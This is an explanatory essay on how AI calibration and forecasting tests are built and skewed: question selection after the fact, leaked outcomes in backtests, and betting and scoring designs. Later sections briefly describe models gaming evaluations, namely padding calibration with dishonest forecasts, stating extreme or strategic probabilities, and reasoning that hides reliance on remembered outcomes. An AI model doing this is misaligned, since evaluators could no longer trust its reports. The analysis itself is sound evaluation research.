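Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models each attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. These figures cover more than wrong answers, because the problems also included ambiguous wording and missing conditions.

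Eight recent models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected test. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If their stated confidence stayed about the same, their apparent overconfidence on those questions fell by the same amount, even though the models hadn't changed. Zhai and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer key, so confidence may help locate faulty questions.

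The corrections may favour the models slightly, since the experts could see the models' answers when deciding whether the key was right. A stricter check would hide the models' answers until the experts had chosen their own.

### The "hallucination rate"

Another widely quoted measure selects questions after the test, based on the model's results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon the month before.

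The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model didn't get right, and only a grader who knows the answers can pick those out. The model has to decide whether to answer without knowing if it will be right. Suppose it is 90% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions, answers them all and gets 900 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and most users would want it to answer. But because it answered all 100 of the questions it got wrong instead of declining, its hallucination rate is 100%, the worst possible.

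The rate can also rank models in the opposite order from the reliability of their answers, as with these two invented models:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 94% |
| Model B | 100 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 53% |

Someone who receives an answer from model B has little reason to trust it, despite the low hallucination rate.

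The rate is more useful for comparing models that know about the same amount. If two models each got 600 of 1,000 questions right, one with a rate of 59% would give 236 wrong answers and one with a rate of 4% would give 16. Because the models behave so differently when they don't know something, about 28% of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with 3% of the second's.

Even then, the rate doesn't measure calibration, because it leaves out the stated probabilities. A wrong answer given with 30% confidence counts as much as one given with 99%. To test calibration, the evaluator could ask for a best answer and a probability on every question, including those the model would otherwise decline, and score them all.

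### Question sets older than the models

The gap between confidence and accuracy is much smaller in tests that don't select questions based on the tested models' mistakes. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

Five of the sets date from 2017 to 2023, and the models from 2024 or later, so nobody can have filtered those sets against these models. They still aren't random samples of what people ask:

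- **BoolQ and SciQ** contain general and scientific trivia.
- **LSAT-AR and SAT-EN** come from admissions exams, whose writers choose questions to separate strong candidates from weak ones.
- **HaluEval** shows the model an answer and asks how likely it is to be correct. Half of the original answers were deliberately false, so the creators largely fixed the share of correct answers in advance.

The models tended to be overconfident on LSAT-AR and HaluEval, but all except the smallest were underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN. Old public questions carry the opposite risk to filtered ones, because a model may have seen the answers in training. This could raise its accuracy more than its stated confidence.

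The 9-point gap is not directly comparable with the errors of 73 to 89 on Humanity's Last Exam. The questions behind the gap were easier, and some of the models were newer. The gap is also a difference between averages, so overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

Michael and colleagues designed the sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty without selecting questions by their results. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability for any guess, so neither luck nor a wrong answer key can affect the score. The objection that a hard-easy effect arises from chance therefore doesn't apply.

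The models still showed the effect. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Michael and colleagues measured how much a model's overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence follows difficulty exactly and 1 means it doesn't change at all. The five models marketed for reasoning averaged 0.17 and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it was about equally confident whether the task was easy or nearly impossible. The prompt contained the information it needed, since a narrower range is obviously harder to hit. This is much better evidence of a fault than a high calibration error on questions that other models had already failed.

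### Choosing questions fairly

The most direct remedy is to specify a population of questions and draw from it at random, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with cities, but the choice of population still affects the score. Hoffrage and Hertwig's *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* describes a study that asked Austrian students which of two randomly drawn US cities was larger. Ten students who saw cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants were underconfident by 1.6 points, while ten who saw only cities with more than 400,000 were overconfident by 12.1. Having heard of a city is a good sign that it is large, but this cue is less reliable when all the cities are large, and the students didn't lower their confidence to match.

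An evaluator should choose the population of questions before testing and match it to the model's intended use. A hospital that wants to know how far to trust a model on drug questions could draw 500 at random from those its staff asked last year. It should drop a question for being unclear only if a reviewer who has seen neither the answer key nor the model's answer agrees.

Random draws may contain few hard questions, and an evaluator who needs more can select them in ways that don't depend on the answers. The evaluator could take every question from a graduate exam, or vary a known source of difficulty, as LifeEval does. They can also select by the model's stated confidence. If a calibrated model is 60% sure of its answers to 300 questions, it should get about 60 of a random 100 of them right. This lets the evaluator test every level of confidence equally well, using only information that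 the model has.

If someone has already filtered the questions by results, reweighting can sometimes correct the score by counting each question in proportion to the number of original questions it represents. In the test with 400 questions, the setter kept one hit in four and every miss, so each hit should count four times and each miss once. The weighted accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, which is the original 80%.

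Reweighting can't work if the filter removed every question the model answered correctly, because no such questions remain to be weighted. The organisers of a test like Humanity's Last Exam would have to keep the rejected questions and add a random sample of them to the test. If 13,000 questions passed and 57,000 didn't, each question in a sample of 1,000 rejected ones would have a weight of 57. The estimate would be rough, because a few lucky answers would count heavily. But the weights depend only on how the setter chose the questions, so the same weights would work for any later model.

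The evaluator can also tell the model how they chose the questions. People seem to adjust for question selection when they judge a whole test. When the students who were 13.8 points overconfident on single general-knowledge questions estimated how many of the 50 they had got right, they were off by only about one on average. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the students drew on experience of similar tests, which usually contain tricky questions. A model that has been told that several leading models failed every question on a test has much less reason to be 90% sure of its answers.

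Questions about the future avoid the problem if the setter writes them before the events. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1987 study in which people predicted the results of upcoming basketball games and also answered general-knowledge questions. People were right less often about the games, but they were also less overconfident about them. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that a setter would need clairvoyance to select games that people will predict wrongly.

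## Forecasting tests built after the events

An evaluator who asks about future events may have to wait months or years for the results, so evaluators often use a backtest. They choose a past date, ask the model to forecast as if from that day, and score the forecasts against what happened next. This lets them test each new model as soon as it comes out.

In a backtest, the evaluator can know every outcome before choosing the questions. Unlike in a trivia test, the evaluator's knowledge often makes the model look better, because traces of the answers reach the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how they reach it through the choice of questions, search engines and training data.

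### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so an evaluator in 2025 knows the answer and might put the question in a backtest. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have confirmed a "yes". A model can therefore deduce the answer "no" from her birth date and the year of the test, without any information about her health.

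Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in existing datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. For this reason, at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset and at least 10% of those in another, PROPHET, needed no forecasting. These figures don't measure how much any model's score rose, because a model benefits only if it knows or guesses the scoring date.

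Other evaluators write their questions from later news articles. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so "yes" becomes a good guess. One such dataset, Daily Oracle, includes a question that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand: whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024.

To measure how much such wording reveals about the answers, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. They report over 80% accuracy on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. (Their appendix instead gives up to 80% for its four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%.) The same method scored only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

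### Search results from after the forecast date

Many forecasting systems search the web, so in a backtest, evaluators usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked these filters on about 390 resolved questions. The filtered results included at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

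They found several causes. A missile database first published in 2017 passed the filter for 2021 but listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a sidebar linking to news from December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also give away an answer. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, the model can infer that there was no war by 2024.

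El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions using different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that contained nothing from after the forecast date, about the same as with no pages at all. The score was 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself. They picked these 93 questions because a search had revealed the answer to each, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

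Removing the leaky pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because search engines also rank old pages using today's knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Removal can also bias the evidence in the model's favor. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it, a filter that deletes the updated page removes a misleading source that a real forecaster would have read.

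A safer method is to save the search results, including the pages and their ranking, while the questions are still open, as Tao and colleagues did for ForecastGym. When they repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters.

Evaluators who didn't save anything in time have weaker options. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) lets models read only posts from before the forecast date in a fixed copy of public Reddit, then compares each forecast with both the outcome and the market price on that date. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI agents to cross-check search results, which reduced leakage from 8.6% to 1.6% in an audit by 47 specialists.

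### Telling the model to forget

Even with clean search results, a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but mainly to warn users that the model's answers may not reflect later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as November 15. They add that this could have been a guess, since by October people were already discussing a November visit.

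Some evaluators use older questions anyway and tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the models' earliest cutoff and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when all the questions were still open.

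If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups. Human forecasters did, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Li and colleagues calculate that the instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. But an illustration in the paper gives scores of 0.11 on older questions without the instruction, 0.13 with it and 0.26 on newer questions, which would mean the instruction closed only 13% of the gap.

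Questions from late 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although it did slightly worse on questions later than both cutoffs. DeepSeek may have remembered the outcomes or known more about the situation in late 2024. The instruction ruled out using both kinds of knowledge, so it did not work in either case.

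Evaluators can't reliably detect the problem by reading the model's reasoning. Models trained specifically for reasoning avoided any mention of later facts in their written reasoning 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the others. Yet they had a larger advantage on the older questions, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others.

Telling a model to ignore a fact can stop it from mentioning that fact, but training on the fact has already changed the model's probabilities. To comply fully, the model would have to work out the probabilities it would have given without part of its training data. An evaluator who relies on the instruction therefore doesn't know what information the model is using.

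### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

Another common check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and to treat better scores on the older questions as a sign that it remembers the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model can do better on older questions without having memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, because they knew more about the period just after their training ended than about later months.

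Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leakage. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on older questions. Without leakage, it might have scored anywhere from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered its score by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions doesn't narrow this range.

The evaluator needs an outside reference, such as a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should become gradually less useful as events get further from the training data, but the system can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff. If its scores suddenly get worse at that date, this suggests leakage.

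The evaluator can also use a control model that has seen none of the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. If the tested model scores 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.22 on later ones, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same questions, then fading knowledge explains 0.03 of the tested model's 0.08 change and leakage explains the other 0.05. The tested model's adjusted score on the older questions is 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19.

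Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a score considerably. Suppose that, without the memory, a model would give a probability of 0.6 to an event that didn't happen, for a squared error of 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, the probability becomes 0.3 and the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of 75%. In general, moving a forecast a share *w* of the way to the right answer removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

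To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens of text, which included invented news reports about forecasting questions. Both copies got the same text, except that the reports stated the outcomes in only one copy's version. That copy's Brier score was better by 0.063 on questions with 64 reports each, but no better on questions with none. Across the affected questions, it was better by 0.024 on average.

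The cutoff method detected the leakage at the right date but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the true average. This was partly because 83% of the reported outcomes were "no", so the copy learned to favour "no", which made it worse on later questions and widened the gap. An evaluator who added 0.052 to the older scores would have made the model look worse than it was. Zhang and Stadie advise reporting a jump at the cutoff as a sign of leakage, but using it to correct the whole test only if further assumptions hold.

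The control method's leakage estimate depends heavily on which model is used as the control. For another Qwen model, the method found no significant leakage with GPT-5, a well-matched control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. That figure comes from a comparison with real-time forecasts by related models, and only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. A comparison with models from other companies gave 0.034, which was not significant. They found no significant leakage in the five models they tested with the control method, but those tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. These methods are therefore better at detecting a problem in a backtest than at correcting its score.

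### When hindsight makes a good model look bad

Choosing questions with hindsight can also lower the score of a model that doesn't consider how the questions were chosen. If an evaluator in 2025 keeps only the resolved questions of the form "will this happen before 2036?", every answer is "yes". The 20% chance that a model sensibly gave each event will look far too low.

Consider a model that gives 500 events a 20% chance and another 500 an 80% chance. Of these, 100 and 400 happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. The evaluator then keeps every event of one kind and a random quarter of the rest:

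| Events the evaluator keeps in full | Share that happened, of those given 20% | Share that happened, of those given 80% | How the probabilities look |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20% | 80% | Right |
| Those that happened | 50% | 94% | Too low |
| Those that didn't happen | 6% | 50% | Too high |
| Those with the less likely result | 50% | 50% | Too extreme |

Questions written from the news resemble the second row. Evaluators who look for interesting questions risk producing the last row, because surprising results are more interesting than expected ones. In that row, the model's Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

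Reweighting can't fix a test written from the news, because nobody has a list of the events that journalists might have reported but didn't. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. Journalists soon stop writing about it, so a test based on the news is unlikely to include a question about its revenue later that year, which is zero. A model that had allowed for such closures would look too pessimistic about the companies that remain in the test.

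### Safer tests and their costs

An evaluator who needs a backtest should start with questions that people wrote before the events, and keep only those for which every possible answer could be checked by the scoring date. Under this rule, the question about Queen Elizabeth can't enter a test until 2026, even though she died in 2022. The rule removes many long-range questions.

The evaluator should also use only events after the model's release. This date is safer than the stated training cutoff because developers rarely change a model's weights after release. They may still update its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Claude's prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although its training data ended in November 2024. Using the release date leaves fewer questions and shorter forecasts, especially when an evaluator compares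 several models, because the events must come after every model's release.

Asking for forecasts before the outcome exists prevents the answer from leaking, but limits the test to upcoming events. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models predicted each of a tournament's 104 matches before kickoff, over 39 days. The test covers only one event, and it can't measure calibration because the models chose a single result in each betting market without giving probabilities.

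Human comparisons also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024 and on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, collects new human forecasts for each tournament. Bots built on language models answer questions that are still open, and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same ones. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, it compared the professionals with ten bots, which it chose by their results on other questions so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

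*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the team of ten bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. A year earlier, their lead had been 20.03 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they are equal. In the spring, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

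Leaked outcomes can't explain the bots' improvement, but it may not come from better reasoning alone. The bots search for news in different ways, which also affects their scores, and some combine several models. To compare the models themselves more fairly, Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt in the spring. GPT-5.1 with a news search service came first, though its confidence interval overlapped with those of the next eleven bots.

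## Who sets the price, who picks the side, and whether the model may decline

A bot in Metaculus's tournaments only has to report probabilities, but a betting test also needs someone to set a price and someone to choose whether to buy or sell at it. How the test assigns these roles determines how much a better-informed tester can win and whether the model does best by stating its true credence.

### De Finetti's first game

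In the classic arrangement, which de Finetti described in 1937, one player names a price for each ticket, and the other decides whether to buy or sell, and how many. It is like sharing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose.

Seidenfeld (2021), in *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules*, points out that the honest price is not always the best one. Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 0.3 but predicts that its opponent will value the ticket at 0.7. If the model sets the price at 0.3, the opponent buys, and the model's expected profit is zero. If it sets the price at 0.6, the opponent still buys, and the model receives 0.30 more whether or not the event happens.

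Seidenfeld's own example uses the midpoint of the two values, here 0.5, which leaves more room for error. If the opponent valued the ticket at 0.55, they would sell at 0.6 instead of buying, and the model's expected loss, by its own probability, would be 0.30.

Suppose a model's credence in an event is 0.3, but its prices are 0.6 for the event and 0.4 for its opposite. These prices are coherent, so a sure-loss test will find nothing wrong. But an evaluator who reads 0.6 as the model's credence will be off by 0.3, and if such events do happen 30% of the time, the model's prices will look badly miscalibrated.

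The honest price is also a poor choice against an opponent who has seen the result. Suppose the model's credence is 0.7. If it names 0.7, it loses 0.3 when the event happens and 0.7 when it doesn't, an average of 0.42. If it names 1, it loses nothing when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 0.30. The model does best by rounding its credence to 0 or 1, so the evaluator learns only whether the credence was above or below 0.5. Rewarding a model in training for its winnings against such an opponent would teach it to sound certain even when it isn't.

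This was a serious problem for de Finetti, who wanted to define credences by the prices people offer. In *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni argue that his definition presupposes that neither player knows the result when they bet. Once the players know it, the only price that avoids a sure loss is the result itself, 0 or 1.

Most of the tests in earlier sections gave models no reason to use such tactics, because the evaluators asked only for probabilities and worked out the bets afterwards. The problem arises when the prompt describes a betting game or when training rewards profit.

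### Separate prices for buying and selling

A model can reduce its losses if it may name two prices, one for buying and one for selling. Suppose it assigns an event a probability of 0.5, 20% of testers know the result, and the rest pick sides at random. At a single price of 0.5, the model loses 0.5 to each informed tester and breaks even on average against the others, so its average loss is 0.10 per trade.

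But a tester's wish to buy is evidence that the event will happen. If it will, the 20 informed testers among the 100 will all want to buy, and so will 40 of the other 80. If it won't, only those 40 will. When a tester asks to buy, the probability of the event is therefore 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6. Likewise, it is 0.4 when a tester asks to sell. The model breaks even only if it sells at 0.60 and buys at 0.40.

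At a credence of 0.5, the gap between the model's selling and buying prices equals the share of testers who know the result. If all testers knew it, the model would sell at 1 and buy at 0, and nobody could profit by trading with it. At a credence of 0.3, with 20% of testers informed, the model would sell at about 0.39 and buy at about 0.22.

Traders call this gap the bid–ask spread, and the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom gave this explanation for it in 1985. Data from a real market partly support it. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, reports that markets with wider spreads had lower forecasting errors, and suggests that these markets attract informed specialists. However, errors were larger in markets that scored high on a measure of informed trading based on lopsided orders. Informed traders also appear to be rare. *Information Aggregation with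 AI Agents* (2026) cites a field study which found that only a small minority of traders were informed, and that only they earned the profits an informed trader should earn.

The model's credence is exactly 0.5 at first, and it becomes 0.40 or 0.60 after a request to sell or to buy. The two prices therefore don't show that its credence is vague.

The spread can also look like incoherence. If an evaluator asks only for buying prices, the model gives 0.40 for the event and 0.40 for its opposite. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program would treat these as selling prices too, and report an arbitrage profit of 0.10 per unit staked. But the model sells each ticket for 0.60, so an evaluator who bought both would pay 1.20 and collect 1.

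Some spreads come from vagueness. In 1961, the statistician Cedric Smith proposed letting people state a lower and an upper probability and decline any bet at a price in between. An evaluator can separate vagueness from defense against a better-informed opponent by telling the model that a program will choose the side at random. The defensive part of the spread should then disappear, and whatever remains reflects vagueness or general caution.

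### Bet or update

*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an online introduction, calls the usual link between credences and bets the "will-to-wager assumption" and notes that in real life people can always decline a bet. The "bet or update" rule lets them decline, but anyone who does must change their credence until the bet no longer looks profitable.

Suppose a tester from the same mixed group offers to sell the model a ticket on heads for 0.45. The model's credence was 0.5, but the offer lowers it to 0.4, so the model should decline. It breaks the rule only if it declines and still reports a credence of 0.5. If the tester had offered the ticket for 0.10, and the low price carried no further information, the model should have accepted.

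People have raised several objections to this rule:

- **The offer may be a trick.** Someone might decline because they suspect a catch in the terms, without learning anything about the event.
- **The price may not reveal what the other person believes.** A tester who thinks a ticket is worth 0.05 might ask 0.30 for it. How far to update then depends on a guess about the tester's strategy.
- **Betting has costs.** Someone who would have to borrow $500 to pay a lost bet may sensibly refuse good odds.

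One suggested alternative is that you don't have to offer bets, but whenever you can take either side of a bet, you must take one. Critics reply that this lets the other person choose when to bet but forces you to bet every time.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using play money and stating the terms in full. The evaluator asks the model for a probability, offers a bet, lets the model accept or decline, and then asks for the probability again in the same session. The evaluator counts a refusal as a fault only if the bet has a positive expected payoff at the model's final probability. Whether the model changed its probability reasonably is a separate question that depends on the information about the evaluator in the prompt.

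### Why informed bettors may find nobody to bet with

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) apply this reasoning to traders who dislike risk and have already made every trade that benefits them all. They prove that if these traders then receive private information, and agree about how to interpret it, the new information can't lead them to trade.

The proof for two traders goes roughly as follows:

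1. Suppose both accept a bet, and this is common knowledge. Each knows that the other accepts, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.
2. There is then a set of situations, which both can recognise, where each trader always accepts. Suppose at least one of them expects to gain there.
3. Before receiving any information, they could have agreed to make this bet whenever one of those situations arose. One would have expected to gain and neither to lose.
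4. But they had already made every trade of that kind, so no such bet can exist.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet of one dollar. Call the traders Ana and Ben. Ana wins the dollar if an event happens, and Ben wins it if the event doesn't. There are five possible clues, with these probabilities:

| Clue | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
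| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ana learns only whether the clue is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Ben learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the clue is 3. Ana knows that it is 3 or 4, so she gives the event a probability of 2/3. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so he gives a probability of 2/3 that the event won't happen. Each therefore thinks the bet is a good one.

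Thinking one step ahead doesn't change this. Ben would accept the bet if the clue was 3 or if it was 4, so Ana learns nothing from his acceptance. But suppose Ana had learned that the clue was 1 or 2. Ben would refuse if it was 1, because the event would then be 80% likely. His acceptance would mean that the clue was 2, which makes the event only 25% likely, so Ana should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse if he learns that the clue is 4 or 5.

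Now Ana can work out that if Ben accepts, the clue must be 3, since he would have refused at 4. The event is then 50% likely, so the bet is worth nothing to her. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she should decline.

A model that reasoned this way would refuse every bet from a tester who bets only to win, so a test shouldn't count refusals as failures. The theorem doesn't rule out all trade, because people also trade for fun or to insure themselves. In the example with the spread, the model could break even only because 80% of testers picked sides at random. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a related argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that some mispricing must remain for informed traders to profit from, because nobody would pay to collect information if prices already reflected all of it.

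### Random prices and the quadratic penalty

De Finetti didn't want people to state separate buying and selling prices. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, recount an example that de Finetti and Savage used against Smith in 1962. Someone may buy any of 200 tickets. The first hundred are priced at 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 euros (a modernised currency), and each pays 100 euros if an event happens. The other hundred have the same prices, but each pays 100 euros if the event doesn't happen.

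A person with a credence of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. If someone with lower and upper probabilities of 0.53 and 0.73 judges each ticket separately, they buy only the 53 cheapest on the event and the 27 cheapest against it.

| Buyer | Total cost | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single credence of 0.63 | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
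| Range of 0.53 to 0.73 | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The second buyer earns 90 less either way. Vicig and Seidenfeld object that this buyer needn't judge the tickets one at a time. The extra 20 tickets cost 910 together and are certain to pay 1,000, so even someone with a vague credence can see they are worth buying.

In the example, the model also has no reason to quote a defensive spread, because the seller fixed all the prices in advance and can't choose which tickets to sell. An evaluator can give the model the same protection with a single ticket and a random price. The model states a probability, and a program then draws a price between 0 and 1. If the price is below the stated probability, the model buys the ticket at that price, and otherwise it sells one at that price.

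Honesty is now the best policy. If a model with a credence of 0.3 states 0.6, it will buy at every price between 0.3 and 0.6, which is more than it thinks the ticket is worth. Averaged over all the prices the program could draw, the model's gain is

½ − (*y* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer's gains in the 200-ticket example follow the same pattern. They equal 4,950 minus 10,000 times the squared error, which gives 3,581 and 981 for a stated probability of 0.63.

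De Finetti switched to the squared-error penalty in about 1960. For one forecast, it equals the Brier score. His second game has only one player, who states a probability and receives this penalty. For a model with a credence of 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.3 and 0.30 if it states 0.6. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating one's actual credence always gives a lower expected penalty than any other answer.

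The new game also detects incoherence. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to an event and 0.70 to its opposite. The nearest coherent answers, 0.45 and 0.55, have a lower total penalty both if the event happens (0.605 instead of 0.65) and if it doesn't (0.405 instead of 0.45).

In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extend this result to other strictly proper scoring rules. If the rule is continuous, as the Brier score is, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every outcome. If the penalty can jump as the forecast changes, there may be no such alternative.

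### Five designs and a tester who has seen the coin

The designs give very different results when the tester has seen how a fair coin landed. The table compares two models that have no indication that the tester has looked. One gives heads a reasonable probability of 0.5, and the other gives it an unreasonable 0.9.

| Design | Average result for the model that says 0.5 | Average result for the model that says 0.9 |
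|---|---|---|
| Tester picks the side at the model's price | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Tester names a price in whole cents, model picks the side | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Program draws a random price | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Tester always sells the model a ticket on heads | 0 | −0.40 |
| Quadratic penalty | −0.25 | −0.41 |

Letting the model pick the side barely protects it if the tester names the price. When the coin shows heads, the tester offers the sensible model a price of 0.51, so the model sells the ticket and loses 0.49. When the coin shows tails, the tester offers 0.49, so the model buys the ticket and again loses 0.49.

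If the side is fixed in advance, the tester can't exploit its extra knowledge, but the test detects only errors in one direction. A model that gave a price of 0.1 would gain 0.40 on average from a tester who always sells it bets on heads at that price, and across many bets, gains from prices that are too low could cancel losses from prices that are too high. A model told the side in advance could also gain more by naming a lower price.

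The random price and the quadratic penalty both separate the sensible model from the foolish one by 0.16. Under either method, the evaluator has no choices to make after the model states its probability. But the program must draw the random price without access to the result, and the evaluator must not discard or repeat draws.

### What a scoring rule leaves open

A scoring rule doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing misleading questions, and a question can be a hint. Few people would ask whether a particular bank will fail this week unless it was in trouble, so a sensible model may give a higher probability than it otherwise would. If the evaluator drew the bank at random from a list and didn't state this in the prompt, that probability will be too high.

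A proper scoring rule also guarantees honesty only if a unit of penalty matters equally in every outcome. Seidenfeld shows this with an example in which a dollar is worth 2/3 of a euro, 1 euro or 2 euros, depending on which of three outcomes occurs. Someone who finds a dollar equally attractive in each outcome will give each outcome a probability of 1/3 if the penalty is in dollars. If the penalty is in euros, the same person will give probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

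The expected total penalty is 2/3 of a dollar or 11/18 of a euro. A dollar and a euro have the same expected value to this person, so they would rather pay in euros. If they could choose a currency for each forecast, they would state 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. These forecasts look incoherent because they don't add up to 1, but they come from one consistent set of preferences. In de Finetti's first game, by contrast, choosing the currency doesn't help an honest player, because every fair bet has an expected value of zero in either currency.

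An AI evaluation could have this problem if a question is about the test itself. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the probability that the evaluator will throw away the test's scores. The penalty matters only if the evaluator keeps the scores, in which case the event didn't happen. Answering 0 therefore minimizes the penalty that counts, whatever probability the model actually assigns to the event.

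Calibration scores used alone are even easier to game, because they aren't proper. Suppose a model has given 70% to ten events and is told that nine of them happened. It could improve its calibration by also giving 70% to three events to which it would otherwise give a probability near zero. If none of the three happens, nine of the 13 events will have happened, or 69%. Under the Brier score, each of those three dishonest forecasts would add a penalty of 0.49.

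### Models that trade in prediction markets

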